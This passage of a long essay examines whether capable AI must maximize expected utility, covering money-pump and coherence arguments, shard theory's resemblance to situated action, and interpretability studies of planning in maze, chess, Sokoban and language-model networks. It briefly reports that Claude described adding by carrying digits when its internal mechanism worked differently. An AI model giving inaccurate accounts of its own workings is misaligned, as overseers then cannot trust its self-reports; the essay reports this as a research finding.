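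Thornley replies that Gustafsson is trying to show what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI needs a prediction of what machines will do. A machine can have a memory, and it would have an obvious reason to use it if forgetting cost money. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* (2024) also observes that the agent in the standard money pump treats each trade as if it were its last.

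Thornley's argument is stronger here, because Gustafsson's principle is much less plausible as a prediction than as a rule of rationality. But the practical difference may be small. Someone who saw the agent swap A+ for B and then refuse A on one occasion could not tell it from an agent that ranked B above A+ and A+ above A. The difference would show only over many occasions, when the agent sometimes kept A+ instead. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to model what an AI will do, though he doesn't argue this at length.

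Incomplete preferences also cause problems that don't involve traders. A common way to represent them is with several utility functions, so that the agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose an agent gives the egg 10 for money and 0 for sentiment, the album 0 and 10, and a painting by its owner's grandfather 4 and 4. The agent prefers neither the egg nor the album to the painting. But a coin flip between the egg and the album has an expected score of 5 on both scales, so the agent prefers the flip to the painting. It does so knowing that it won't prefer the item it gets to the painting.

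*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes a principle that forbids this. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than some outcome of the other. The paper proves that, given a rich enough range of options, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both this principle and independence. Agents with complete preferences don't have to choose between the two.

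Some researchers want AI systems to allow for incomplete preferences, where a person can't rank one option against another. Developers often train a system on people's choices between pairs of answers, without letting anyone say that two answers can't be compared. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a rational person forced to choose between such answers may pick arbitrarily, and a system that assumes she has a single utility function may treat her picks as mistakes. The paper recommends giving the system several utility functions instead of one. This is a reason for designers to want incomplete preferences, but it isn't evidence that capable systems will have them.

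### Are the other three axioms safer?

Circular preferences are the easiest to exploit with a money pump. An agent that foresaw all three trades might refuse the first, but *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump for agents that reason backward from the last trade. In that pump, looking ahead leads the agent to make a losing move that ends the trading.

But transitivity requires more than avoiding circular preferences. Someone might prefer A to B and B to C, but be indifferent between A and C. This breaks transitivity, yet to money-pump her, a trader would first have to persuade her to swap A for C, and she has no reason to. Mongin's *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012) noted that the classic argument doesn't cover such cases. Gustafsson had tried to extend it by replacing the options with lotteries, which required a further principle about choosing under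 uncertainty. Thornley accuses Omohundro of treating an argument against circular preferences as an argument for transitivity.

A stronger defense of independence comes from Peter Hammond, who showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and always chooses by looking only at what is still possible. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) accepts this result but points out that an agent could give up the second condition and keep the first. Such an agent, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute, picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. In the example with the switch, it pays a penny for the risky setting and leaves the switch there when the coin lands tails, so it pays only once, for a gamble it wanted.

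Another kind of agent would foresee that it would switch back, and so would never pay the first penny. The pump exploits neither agent, though both violate independence. The resolute agent has to turn down a guaranteed $1 million that it would take if the offer came without any history. This is no stranger than keeping a promise that has become inconvenient, and the agent doesn't lose money by it, though defenders of independence find it perverse.

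There is no true money pump for continuity. Bales describes the nearest thing, based on Gustafsson's work. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but won't accept any chance of C, however small, to get A instead of B. On some further assumptions, it will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of C, a 0.01% chance, or any smaller one. The agent gets something for its penny each time, though paying may seem foolish. Bales imagines an AI that considers the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad. It would pay to avoid any chance of that, and it isn't obvious that a capable system wouldn't be built this way.

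### A claim precise enough to disprove

Part of the dispute is about what "coherence theorem" means. Several readers told Thornley that his title was false because the results in his table are theorems about coherence. One compared him to someone who denies that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions might not hold. Thornley answered that he was following earlier writers, who had used the term for a result that connects failing to maximize expected utility with dominated strategies.

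Readers also made a more serious complaint, that hardly anyone believed every advanced AI would maximize expected utility exactly, since a very powerful system could break an axiom in some tiny matter that never came up. They wanted an example of a powerful, useful system whose incomplete preferences made a difference. Thornley said he was attacking the weaker claim that every agent that isn't a maximizer will choose a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. His rule about options already turned down answers that claim well, but it isn't the example readers wanted.

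A few months later, *Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) turned the general idea into a precise conjecture about games played over many turns, and disproved it. In the counterexample, a player can refuse to play or pick a number. She loses if her number matches a hidden whole number and wins otherwise. She prefers winning to not playing, and not playing to losing.

Refusing isn't dominated, because any number she picks might be the hidden one. But it doesn't maximize expected utility, whatever probabilities and utilities she has. There are infinitely many whole numbers, so she must consider some extremely unlikely. Even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, she can pick a number with less than one chance in two million of being the hidden one, and playing then has higher expected utility than refusing.

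The counterexample works only if the hidden number has infinitely many possible values. If it were between 1 and 100, with every number equally likely, refusing would be the best choice for anyone who thought losing was more than 99 times as bad as winning was good. According to the post, the conjecture holds for games in which only the first turn matters, but it remains open for games with a fixed limit on the number of turns. One commenter thought "dominated" was too narrow a word for what is wrong with a player who refuses every bet she could conceivably lose. That seems right, but calling a bet good already assumes that she should weigh odds, which the conjecture was supposed to justify. The counterexample therefore refutes the general claim but shows little about realistic problems.

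Conversely, maximizing expected utility does not always protect an agent from dominated choices, according to *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026). The result applies to Savage's original framework, which requires infinitely many possible states of the world and gives a probability to every set of them. Suppose the states are the positive whole numbers. Each number can have probability zero even though some number is certain to come up. An act that yields 1/*n* units of utility if the number is *n* is better in every state than an act that always yields nothing. But the chance that *n* is 1,000 or less is zero, so the first act's expected utility is at most 1/1,000. The same reasoning works for any larger number, so its expected utility must be zero. An expected utility maximizer is therefore indifferent between the two acts.

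Standard probability theory avoids this by not allowing an infinite sequence of zeros to add up to one, but it leaves some sets of states without a probability. So the result is a problem for people who rely on Savage's theorem exactly as he stated it, but probably not for anyone designing a machine.

### Would an AI bother to avoid exploitation?

Even a perfect set of money pumps would show only that an agent could lose, and Bales doubts that AI systems would bother to rule this out. He points out that successful organizations haven't. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can make their preferences circular. Suppose Alice ranks Z first, then X, then Y; Bob ranks X first, then Y, then Z; and Carol ranks Y first, then Z, then X. Each ranking is consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies compete fiercely, yet this weakness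 doesn't seem to put those with such boards out of business.

Bales also cites research suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. One explanation is that people notice more about the world and have more complicated preferences, which are harder to keep consistent. These comparisons don't prove anything about AI, as Bales says, but they make it less obvious that a smarter system must be more coherent.

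Immunity to money pumps is useful only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, has the goods it wants, and chooses to exploit it. Bostrom had made a similar point about bookmakers. Bales adds that satisfying the axioms is weak protection anyway, because fraudsters usually lie to people rather than exploit cyclic preferences. A perfect expected-utility maximizer with false information will also hand over its money.

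The protection also has drawbacks. Exact maximization takes too much computation when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, and effort spent on consistency could have gone into something else, such as understanding the stock market. An AI might even have a reason not to make its successor's preferences consistent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor with the same preferences except that it prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, even though its maker prefers C.

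Bales thinks these drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits of complete immunity. He still expects the risk of exploitation to push AI systems somewhat closer to maximizing expected utility, mainly in situations they meet often or where people could take advantage of them. This claim is much weaker than premise 2, and the strength of the push depends on how developers train and use the systems.

### What the theorems leave to evidence

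An agent that satisfies all four axioms has preferences that fit a utility function. The theorems don't show that a capable agent must satisfy the axioms, and an agent that does might be as harmless as the twitching robot. An agent with gaps in its preferences can also avoid losses by remembering what it has turned down. Premise 2 may still be true, but its defenders need evidence about what AI systems want and how they choose.

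In the example of the child and the cupboard door, if the child really values juice she can see more than juice she remembers, she gets what she wants each time she pays. If she doesn't, someone who controls the door can take $2 from her repeatedly, until she remembers the last time and refuses. The theorems don't show which of these is true of her, or whether she will ever meet such a person. They also don't show whether she would respond by settling on one preference for good or just by asking somebody to keep the door shut.

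## Is this a rediscovery of situated action?

A child who asks somebody to keep the cupboard door shut manages her own preferences by changing her surroundings. Suchman, Agre and Chapman closely studied how people use their surroundings, so writers on alignment may seem to have rediscovered situated action.

Pope, Turner, janus and the others might have taken their ideas from situated action, directly or through someone else. They might have reached the same thesis independently. Or the views might only look alike, because they all stress context and reject the picture of an agent that works everything out from a single goal.

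### Who credits whom?

In the 2022 essay that introduced shard theory, Pope and Turner referred readers to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes for the claim that the cortex starts out more or less random, and to the book *On Intelligence* for the claim that the brain learns by prediction. CHAI gives the theory's starting points as reinforcement learning and predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and learns from its mistakes. Suchman, Agre and Chapman aren't mentioned, and the main texts on simulators and coherence arguments don't appear to credit them either. The comparison with situated action is therefore an interpretation, not an influence that the later writers have acknowledged.

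A missing citation is weak evidence of rediscovery, since people often pick up ideas without learning whose they were. But the early paper most like shard theory was hard to come across. Chapman and Agre presented *Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity* at a conference in 1986. About thirty years later, Chapman put the text on his website, Meaningness, because he couldn't find it anywhere else online. He wrote that their other papers had several thousand citations and this one seemed to have two.

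By then, Chapman thought researchers on embodied cognition had rediscovered many of the same ideas without knowing about the earlier work. These researchers hold that thinking depends on how a person's body interacts with the world. He and Agre had themselves borrowed heavily from others. In the Oddly Influenced podcast episode *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, he said that their ideas went back decades and arguably centuries, and that "What was novel was that we wrote code." The biggest influence on the 1986 paper was a photocopy of a then unpublished book about Heidegger by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.

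Chapman and Agre also reported that many researchers had come to a similar view independently, usually because a practical problem had forced them to, such as programming a mobile robot or finding that planning took too much computation. If different problems led people to this view in the 1980s, the problem of how people come to have their values could have done the same in 2022. So independent discovery is plausible, provided that the later writers did arrive at the same thesis.

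### The views side by side

| | Situated action | Shard theory | Simulators | Coherence critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | The situation, as it bears on what the agent is doing | Shards that the situation or the agent's own thoughts activate | The text so far, which makes some characters likelier than others | No claim |
| What are plans for? | The agent interprets them while deciding what to do | Shards bid for plans, which come from a planner built out of habits | Characters can make them, but the network need not | No claim |
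| Where does the organization lie? | Between the agent and its surroundings, including other people | Mostly in the agent | In patterns the network learned from text, together with the conversation | No claim |
| Does learning explain it? | Not in Pengi; partly in the 1986 paper | Yes, through reward and prediction | Yes, through predicting text and then post-training | No claim |
| What supports it? | Recordings of people, observation of daily life, and programs | Neuroscience, everyday examples and experiments on networks | Arguments about training, and experiments on networks | Proofs and counterexamples |

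An example from Oddly Influenced illustrates the difference over organization. Chapman describes a student household with a stack of mismatched bowls. People take a good bowl from near the top, eat their cereal, wash the bowl and put it back on top. Suppose the stack, from the top down, is chipped, good, chipped, good. After two people use the good bowls and return them, it is good, good, chipped, chipped. If a party scrambles the stack, it is back in order within a few breakfasts. The bowls get sorted without anyone deciding to sort them or necessarily noticing that they are sorted.

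A shard theorist could explain that someone reaches for a good bowl because she has had nicer breakfasts out of good bowls. But the order of the stack depends on both this habit and the way stacks work. If the household kept its bowls side by side on a shelf, the same habit wouldn't sort them. Searching these people's brains for a desire to sort bowls therefore wouldn't explain the order. Their sorting also fails the test for goal-directed behavior, since they wouldn't look for another way to sort the bowls if something interfered.

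The simulator account has a similar division of labor. Pengi's central system has no memory, so the visual system has to supply the situation afresh at every tick of the game. A language model also goes back to the conversation each time it picks a word, and much of what keeps a character consistent is written there. For example, a character remains a thief partly because she was described as one earlier in the text.

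The column for coherence critiques is nearly empty because these critiques make only a negative claim and leave open how a capable agent does act. They are as compatible with views Suchman rejected as they are with situated action. Thornley's agent with preferential gaps relies on foreseeing its trades, and the resolute agent sticks to its initial plan. Neither maximizes expected utility, but both are more like the European navigator with his chart than the Trukese one. Among the critics, Grace comes closest to situated action with her machine made of reflexes, although a fixed list of reflexes isn't what Suchman had in mind.

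### From habit to plan

Shard theory most resembles the earlier work on situated action in its account of where planning comes from. In its example, a baby starts with a reflex for grabbing juice and ends up with a crude planner built from simpler habits. Chapman and Agre argued in 1986 that abstract reasoning, including planning, develops out of concrete activity and is made of the same parts. An experienced driver doesn't have to think about driving, and she needs a plan or a schedule only when routine fails, such as when she has too many things to do.

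Chapman and Agre also suggested some steps in between. Someone vacuuming a dining room might move a chair, vacuum under it, move the next chair, and so on, without ever thinking of this as switching between two jobs. Once she sees it that way, it should occur to her to move all the furniture first. They called this kind of discovery internalization. They admitted they didn't know how it happens in general, but "reluctantly" suspected some brute-force statistical process.

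Imagination comes from a further step. Suppose one part of the brain can send signals along the pathways that normally carry information from the eyes. Another part will then react as if it were seeing something. If the brain also temporarily disconnects the muscles, the person can find out what she would do in a situation without doing it. By repeating this, and guessing each time how the world would respond, she can run through a whole routine in her head. Chapman and Agre thought this activity was as situated as any other, except that the situation was imaginary.

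This closely resembles Pope and Turner's account of the baby, whose rule is to move if doing so would bring a juice pouch into view. In both accounts, an agent that already responds to what it sees begins to respond to what it predicts it would see.

Both also need an explanation of how the agent learns to predict. For this, Chapman and Agre relied on Gary Drescher, who had designed a learning program based on Jean Piaget's observations of infants but was still building it in 1986. The program would start with only basic sensations, collect regularities of the form "if these conditions hold and I do this, those conditions will follow", and invent new conditions to stand for things it couldn't currently sense. A baby needs a condition like that to believe that there is juice behind her.

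Chapman also has an example that resembles the hidden Oreo. He describes coming home in winter, pushing a bicycle loaded with groceries, with a dozen things to do at once. One of his rules is to lock the door before he leaves the front hall, because he knows he will forget once he is somewhere else. Like the person hiding the Oreo, he is planning around his own later responses, though he expects to forget something rather than to want it. The 1986 paper is about how people get things done and has very little on what they value. Reward, which forms values in shard theory, plays no part in Chapman and Agre's account.

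Chapman and Agre gave culture a much larger role. Bicycle manuals tell people who take apart a freewheel, part of the rear hub, to lay the pieces on the ground in the order they came off. The row of pieces is a plan for reassembly that is on the ground rather than in anyone's head, and the mechanic still has to look to see how each piece fits. Chapman and Agre suggested that people may be able to remember lists of things to do because they have internalized arrangements like this. They thought most techniques of abstract thought were passed on through culture, whereas the baby in Pope and Turner's story works out her planner for herself. Pope and Turner agreed that people also acquire values from their culture and by imitation, but they left this for later.

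On this one point, "rediscovery" is fair if it means reaching a similar claim independently. Shard theorists might still learn something from the earlier version. Ngo and others complained that shard theory didn't explain how simple heuristics turn into a planner, and internalization and imagination are at least proposals about that middle stage, though nobody had shown that they worked. Dreyfus wrote kindly to Chapman and Agre that practically everything in the paper was wrong, and Chapman eventually decided that the criticism was entirely correct.

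### What an action counts as

Suchman's main claim has no real counterpart in shard theory. She argued that people work out together what an action means, by responding to each other. On Oddly Influenced, Chapman explains the idea with the example of an announcer who says "and now this" before a commercial break, where "now" and "this" refer to something different every time. The sociologists he and Suchman drew on thought nearly everything people say depends to some extent on its circumstances, and so does what they do.

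A nod in a lecture shows that someone is following, but at an auction it can be a bid. Shard theory might use a person's history of rewards to explain why she nods more in one place than in the other, but that history doesn't explain why the nod at the auction is a bid. For that, the auctioneer has to take it as one, and she has to let him. If she says at once that she was only greeting a friend, he may go back to the previous bidder.

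For a shard theorist, then, "context-dependent" means that context changes what an agent is inclined to do, while for Suchman it means that context also changes what the agent has done.

Other people do appear in the debate about shard theory, but mostly as a source of rewards. One reader of the 2022 essay argued that people become cooperative because they live in a society whose reactions they can't ignore, and doubted that this would work for a more powerful being. A defender of the theory replied that other people's reactions matter only through the reinforcement they cause, so developers could aim to supply the right reinforcement directly. This reply is reasonable if everyone agrees on which behavior was cooperative. If they disagree, developers have to decide which behavior counts as cooperative before they can reward it, and Suchman's work suggests that they can't always decide this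 from a list prepared in advance.

Another critic thought that human values come mainly from a long process of social construction and reach people through language. This is closer to Suchman's view, but it is about how a society passes down its values over generations, while she focused on how two people work out what is happening between them over a few seconds.

The simulator account comes even closer to situated action, because the user's side of the conversation helps determine which character the model plays. But it lacks the checking that Suchman found in ordinary conversation. A language model can narrow down the likely characters without anyone making sure that the user has the same one in mind.

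Some alignment researchers have made interaction central. Kanwal and Tran argue that people construct their preferences partly through interacting with technology that adapts to them, so they object to treating preferences as fixed targets for an AI system to infer. On their account, a system that is always around will help shape what its users want. They draw on constructivist social theory, psychology, and behavioral economics. But they model preferences as layered variables that change over time, and treat alignment as the problem of controlling that change. This is still far from the close observation used in research on situated action, such as watching two people struggle to use a photocopier.

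### Other proposed ancestors

Readers of the shard theory essay noticed many resemblances to earlier work, but seldom to situated action. One reader thought that Pope and Turner had perhaps derived the theory of constructed preferences from first principles. This theory from behavioral economics holds that people often have no existing preference and must work one out when they need it. The reader quoted the economist Douglas Bernheim, who says that he adds up the many aspects of his experience only when he needs to, for example to make a choice or answer a question about his well-being, and that the weight he gives each aspect may depend on the context.

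Turner agreed that both views stress context and reject the idea that people secretly have a true utility function. But he denied that shard theory rederived Bernheim's work. Bernheim wants to find the situations in which people choose with good information, and to infer their preferences from those choices. Shard theory is meant to predict which circuits form in a brain and what choices they lead to. Turner accepted that shard theory could serve as a hypothesis about where context-sensitive preferences come from, which seems right.

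In the economic literature, *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) says that constructing preferences is no threat to rationality if people do it in a reasonable way. The principles of coherent choice, which this is commonly thought to break, assume that the context gives the chooser no relevant information. In an experiment with unfamiliar options, she may learn quite a lot from the context. In the cupboard example, if an open door usually means that an adult has said yes to juice, the child has a good reason to choose differently when it is open. The earlier version ruled this out by stipulating that the door made no real difference, but we can seldom be sure of that in real contexts.

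Alignment researchers have used this literature directly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes researchers who model human behavior as roughly maximizing expected utility, partly on the grounds that preferences are constructed. Alignment researchers could therefore reach a context-dependent view of people through economics, without reading Suchman.

Ngo's candidate was Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which explains intelligence as the work of many simple parts that combine into larger ones. Minsky co-founded the MIT laboratory where Agre and Chapman worked, so he is a possible common influence.

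Someone else pointed to options in hierarchical reinforcement learning, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described in 1999. An option is a small policy for a stretch of behavior, such as getting to the door, and a higher-level controller can switch it on and off. Like a shard, it can be learned from reward and suits some situations better than others. But an option normally controls behavior by itself until it stops, whereas several shards can influence the same decision.

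The most striking parallel came from *The Hungry Brain*, a book about the brain and overeating. It describes how a lamprey, an eel-like parasitic fish, decides what to do. Separate regions of its brain promote separate behaviors, such as fleeing or building a nest. Each region sends a "bid" to a structure called the striatum, and the bid's strength depends on the lamprey's surroundings and internal state. The basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, hold back every behavior by default. The striatum selects the strongest bid, and the basal ganglia then let that behavior go ahead. The earlier example of the juice and the friend follows the same rule and also uses the word "bid". The reader who brought up the book took it as independent evidence that shard theory was broadly right. It gives some support to the claim about bidding, but not to the claim that reinforcement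 creates the bidders, because the description doesn't explain how a lamprey comes to have them.

A harsher critic said that almost none of the theory's true claims were original, that most were already in work on predictive processing or on minds made of several agents, and that the new vocabulary made this older research hard to find. The complaint about originality is less damaging than it sounds, since predictive processing is one of the theory's stated starting points. The complaint about vocabulary is a good one, and it also applies to situated action. Nobody who searched for "shards" would have found "indexical-functional representation", which is what Chapman and Agre called deictic representation in 1986.

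Shard theory's resemblance to situated action is less surprising given how many related theories there are. Much of the resemblance is common to any theory in which many small parts respond to circumstances and none controls the others.

### Chapman on the dangers of AI

Chapman still considers AI dangerous. In *Better without AI* (2023), he warns of "moderate apocalypses", disasters as bad as the worst wars and oppressions in history. He sets aside human extinction, which he associates with extreme science fiction, and says his subject is "not malevolent robots".

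He worries that AI systems nobody understands are already making major social and cultural decisions. People may lose the ability to make sense of the world, and so to act, and become helpless. Or they may attack the machines and destroy systems they need to survive. He suggests seven kinds of action to guard against such disasters.

Chapman was writing when ChatGPT was new, and he dismisses the possibility of extinction without arguing against it. But the disasters he describes don't require a machine that maximizes utility or even wants anything. Like the order of the bowls, they could come from how people and machines respond to each other, without anyone intending them.

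## Do trained networks run on triggered heuristics, on plans or on both?

Chapman and Agre suspected that planning grows out of habits and uses the same parts, and Pope and Turner thought much the same about the baby and her juice. Neither pair could look inside a learner to check, but researchers can do this with a trained neural network by recording all its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

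Researchers often read a network's activations with a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from them alone, such as where a chess piece will move next. If a probe succeeds, the information is in the network, but the network may not be using it. So researchers also change the activations while the network is running and check whether its behavior changes as they predicted.

### The cheese and the corner

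*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023) reports a fairly direct test of shard theory on a network that is tiny by present standards. An earlier group had used reinforcement learning to train the network to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes, always placing the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues put the cheese anywhere in the maze and watched where the network went.

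The network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner forked at some square. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used only three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The distances were from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the maze path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line.

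The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers allowed for walking distance. An agent that liked cheese and disliked walking would have no reason to care about the straight-line distance, since it can't go through walls. Like the open cupboard door in the juice example, a short straight line makes the reward more conspicuous without making it easier to get.

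The researchers' findings are hard to describe with a single utility function, though the three distances still left more than a sixth of the network's choices unexplained. One function would have fit if the network had gone to the cheese in every maze, as its designers intended. One might also have fit if only walking distance had mattered and the network had traded off cheese, corner and steps at fixed rates.

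The researchers then tried to control the network. About halfway through it, the activations form 128 grids, 11 of which tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers raised one number in one grid, out of 32,768 across all 128, the network often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 grids, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

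Another edit weakened the pull of the cheese, and a third strengthened the pull of the corner. Applied together, the two edits had both effects. This surprised the researchers, who had thought the edits might interfere with each other. The result is consistent with the network having two separate influences on its decisions.

However, the edits are weaker evidence for shards than they seem. The edit that weakened the cheese's influence often made the network behave as if it saw no cheese there. Deceiving a perfect expected-utility maximizer about where the cheese was could redirect it in the same way. The choices at the forks are better evidence, and most of them recurred in over a dozen similar networks with different training regions for the cheese. But the study didn't look for planning, so it doesn't establish how the network finds a route once it is heading somewhere. Later researchers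 used similar edits to look for plans in networks with harder tasks.

### How a language model subtracts

Arithmetic is a good place to look for heuristics because the standard method is well known, so we can tell when a network isn't using it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models, all now old, as they answered problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out steps.

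About 200 neurons (the network's individual units) in each layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do most of the arithmetic. Most of them responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the score of the numbers in that range. In a simplified example, a second neuron favors answers ending in 8 and a third favors answers between 140 and 165. Each neuron favors many numbers, but 158 is the only one that all three favor. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns of roughly this sort.

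They then silenced the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit that type's pattern, and by less on other problems. If the models had subtracted column by column, as children learn to at school, every problem would have gone through the same few steps, and damage to those steps should have lowered accuracy about equally on all problems.

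The researchers chose which kinds of pattern to look for, so they may have missed others. The models also read a number like 226 as a single symbol, which makes it hard to work on one column at a time. A model that reads digits separately might use a different method, and a model that is allowed to write out its working can use the school method.

In 2025 Anthropic reported a similar finding for its small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku (Transformer Circuits Thread). When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 and another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what happens inside it.

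These rules are broader than they sound. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active on a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute when a measurement ended. That measurement had started at minute 6, and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature is a good example of what Chapman had argued against Ginsberg, that a rule which ignores most of its input can cover a vast number of situations.

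### Does a chess network look ahead?

The chess engine Stockfish looks ahead because its programmers wrote a search program. Leela Chess Zero, another engine, normally combines a search program with a neural network, but the network can choose a move by itself in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network itself had learned to look ahead.

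They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should have some information about h4 before it moves the knight.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, and recorded the network's activations. They then ran the network on the original board but swapped in the recorded activations for one square. Swapping the activations for the third move's destination square reduced the probability of the correct first move by an average equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged a fall from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also identify the third move's destination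 from the activations 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

A network that only recognized promising patterns in the current position would have been unlikely to treat h4 differently from other squares. This is good evidence of look-ahead, but the researchers had picked puzzles that seemed to require it, and the evidence concerned a single line of play. Planning, in the sense used here, requires comparing possible courses of action, which Jenner and his coauthors hadn't tested for.

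*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers alternative lines of play and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looked ahead depended heavily on the position.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then showed that the network sometimes finds the right move by looking ahead but plays a different one. They read out the move the network would have made after each of its 15 layers, and gathered 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at some point in the middle but later layers replaced it. The usual signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker. In most of them the right move was a sacrifice or some other forcing move, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

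The researchers think this happens because the late layers favor safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its moves. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its score rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, though it failed some that it had solved before.

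The network showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, so it did not simply fail to plan. The adjustment also worked better than a random one, which supports caution as the explanation. The network seems to contain both a planner and a set of habits that sometimes override it. This is close to the shard theorists' picture, in which a plan has to compete with other influences. However, the causal tests covered only one network, and nobody has worked out how the preference for safe play operates inside it.

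The network also has a second output that estimates its chance of winning from any position. In 97% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network played, so the network wasn't maximizing its chance of winning by its own estimates. The engine did find the right moves when the search program was switched on and given enough time. The complete engine is closer to an expected-utility maximizer than the network inside it because engineers added search, which compares the results of many moves.

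### Plans for pushing boxes

Leela's network learned from games in which a search program had chosen the moves, so it had examples of planning to imitate. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that had no such examples. The agent learned the puzzle game Sokoban from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure.

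In this version of Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Bush and his coauthors counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets before the agent had made the moves. The paths grew over successive rounds of computation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, the agent seemed to start planning a short route, find it blocked, and replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, its plans became more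 accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from this extra time at about the time the probes could first detect its plans.

For the main test, they built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the agent's activations to put the long route into its plan. When the routes were for the agent itself to walk, it took the long one 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size led it to take the long route around 30% of the time. When the routes were for a box, the edits worked 56% to 81% of the time.

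Editing the arrows changed what the agent did, so it was using them. The agent also gained from standing still, which it wouldn't have if it reacted only to the present board. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples. The researchers also found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, but said it remained an open question whether a general agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

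*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar network. The network stores planned pushes in particular grids of activations, somewhat as the maze network stores the position of the cheese. Fixed connections extend each path one square at a time. An obstacle produces a negative value that spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

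Each of these connections is about as simple as one of Grace's reflexes. It responds to what is in the neighboring squares and makes no comparisons, but together the connections search for a route and back out of dead ends. A network can therefore build a planner out of local rules, so "heuristics or plans" is partly a false choice. This supports Chapman and Agre's claim that planning is made of the same parts as habit, but not their claim that habits come first, because the study describes the finished network and not how it developed.

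### The rhyme at the end of the line

Anthropic's researchers tested whether a language model, which writes one word at a time, can plan ahead. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the last word to look for a rhyme.

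When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and wrote different words leading up to it. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the next line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The same edit at other positions in the text had no effect. If the model had been improvising, the edit would have worked no better at the line break than elsewhere.

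The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed planning in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. Results for other models are also mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reported that intervening at the line break changed the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that only the larger Qwen-3 models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, chose a rhyme in advance. It concluded that these models didn't plan backward from the rhyme to the words before it, although changing the rhyme altered some of those words.

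*Where's the Plan?* (2026) explains that probes aren't enough to show planning, because a position in the text may contain information that predicts the coming rhyme without influencing it. Its stricter test is whether swapping in activations from another couplet changes the rhyme. At the line break, only Gemma-3-27B passed. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly counts a word as planned only if it influences everything the model writes on the way to it.

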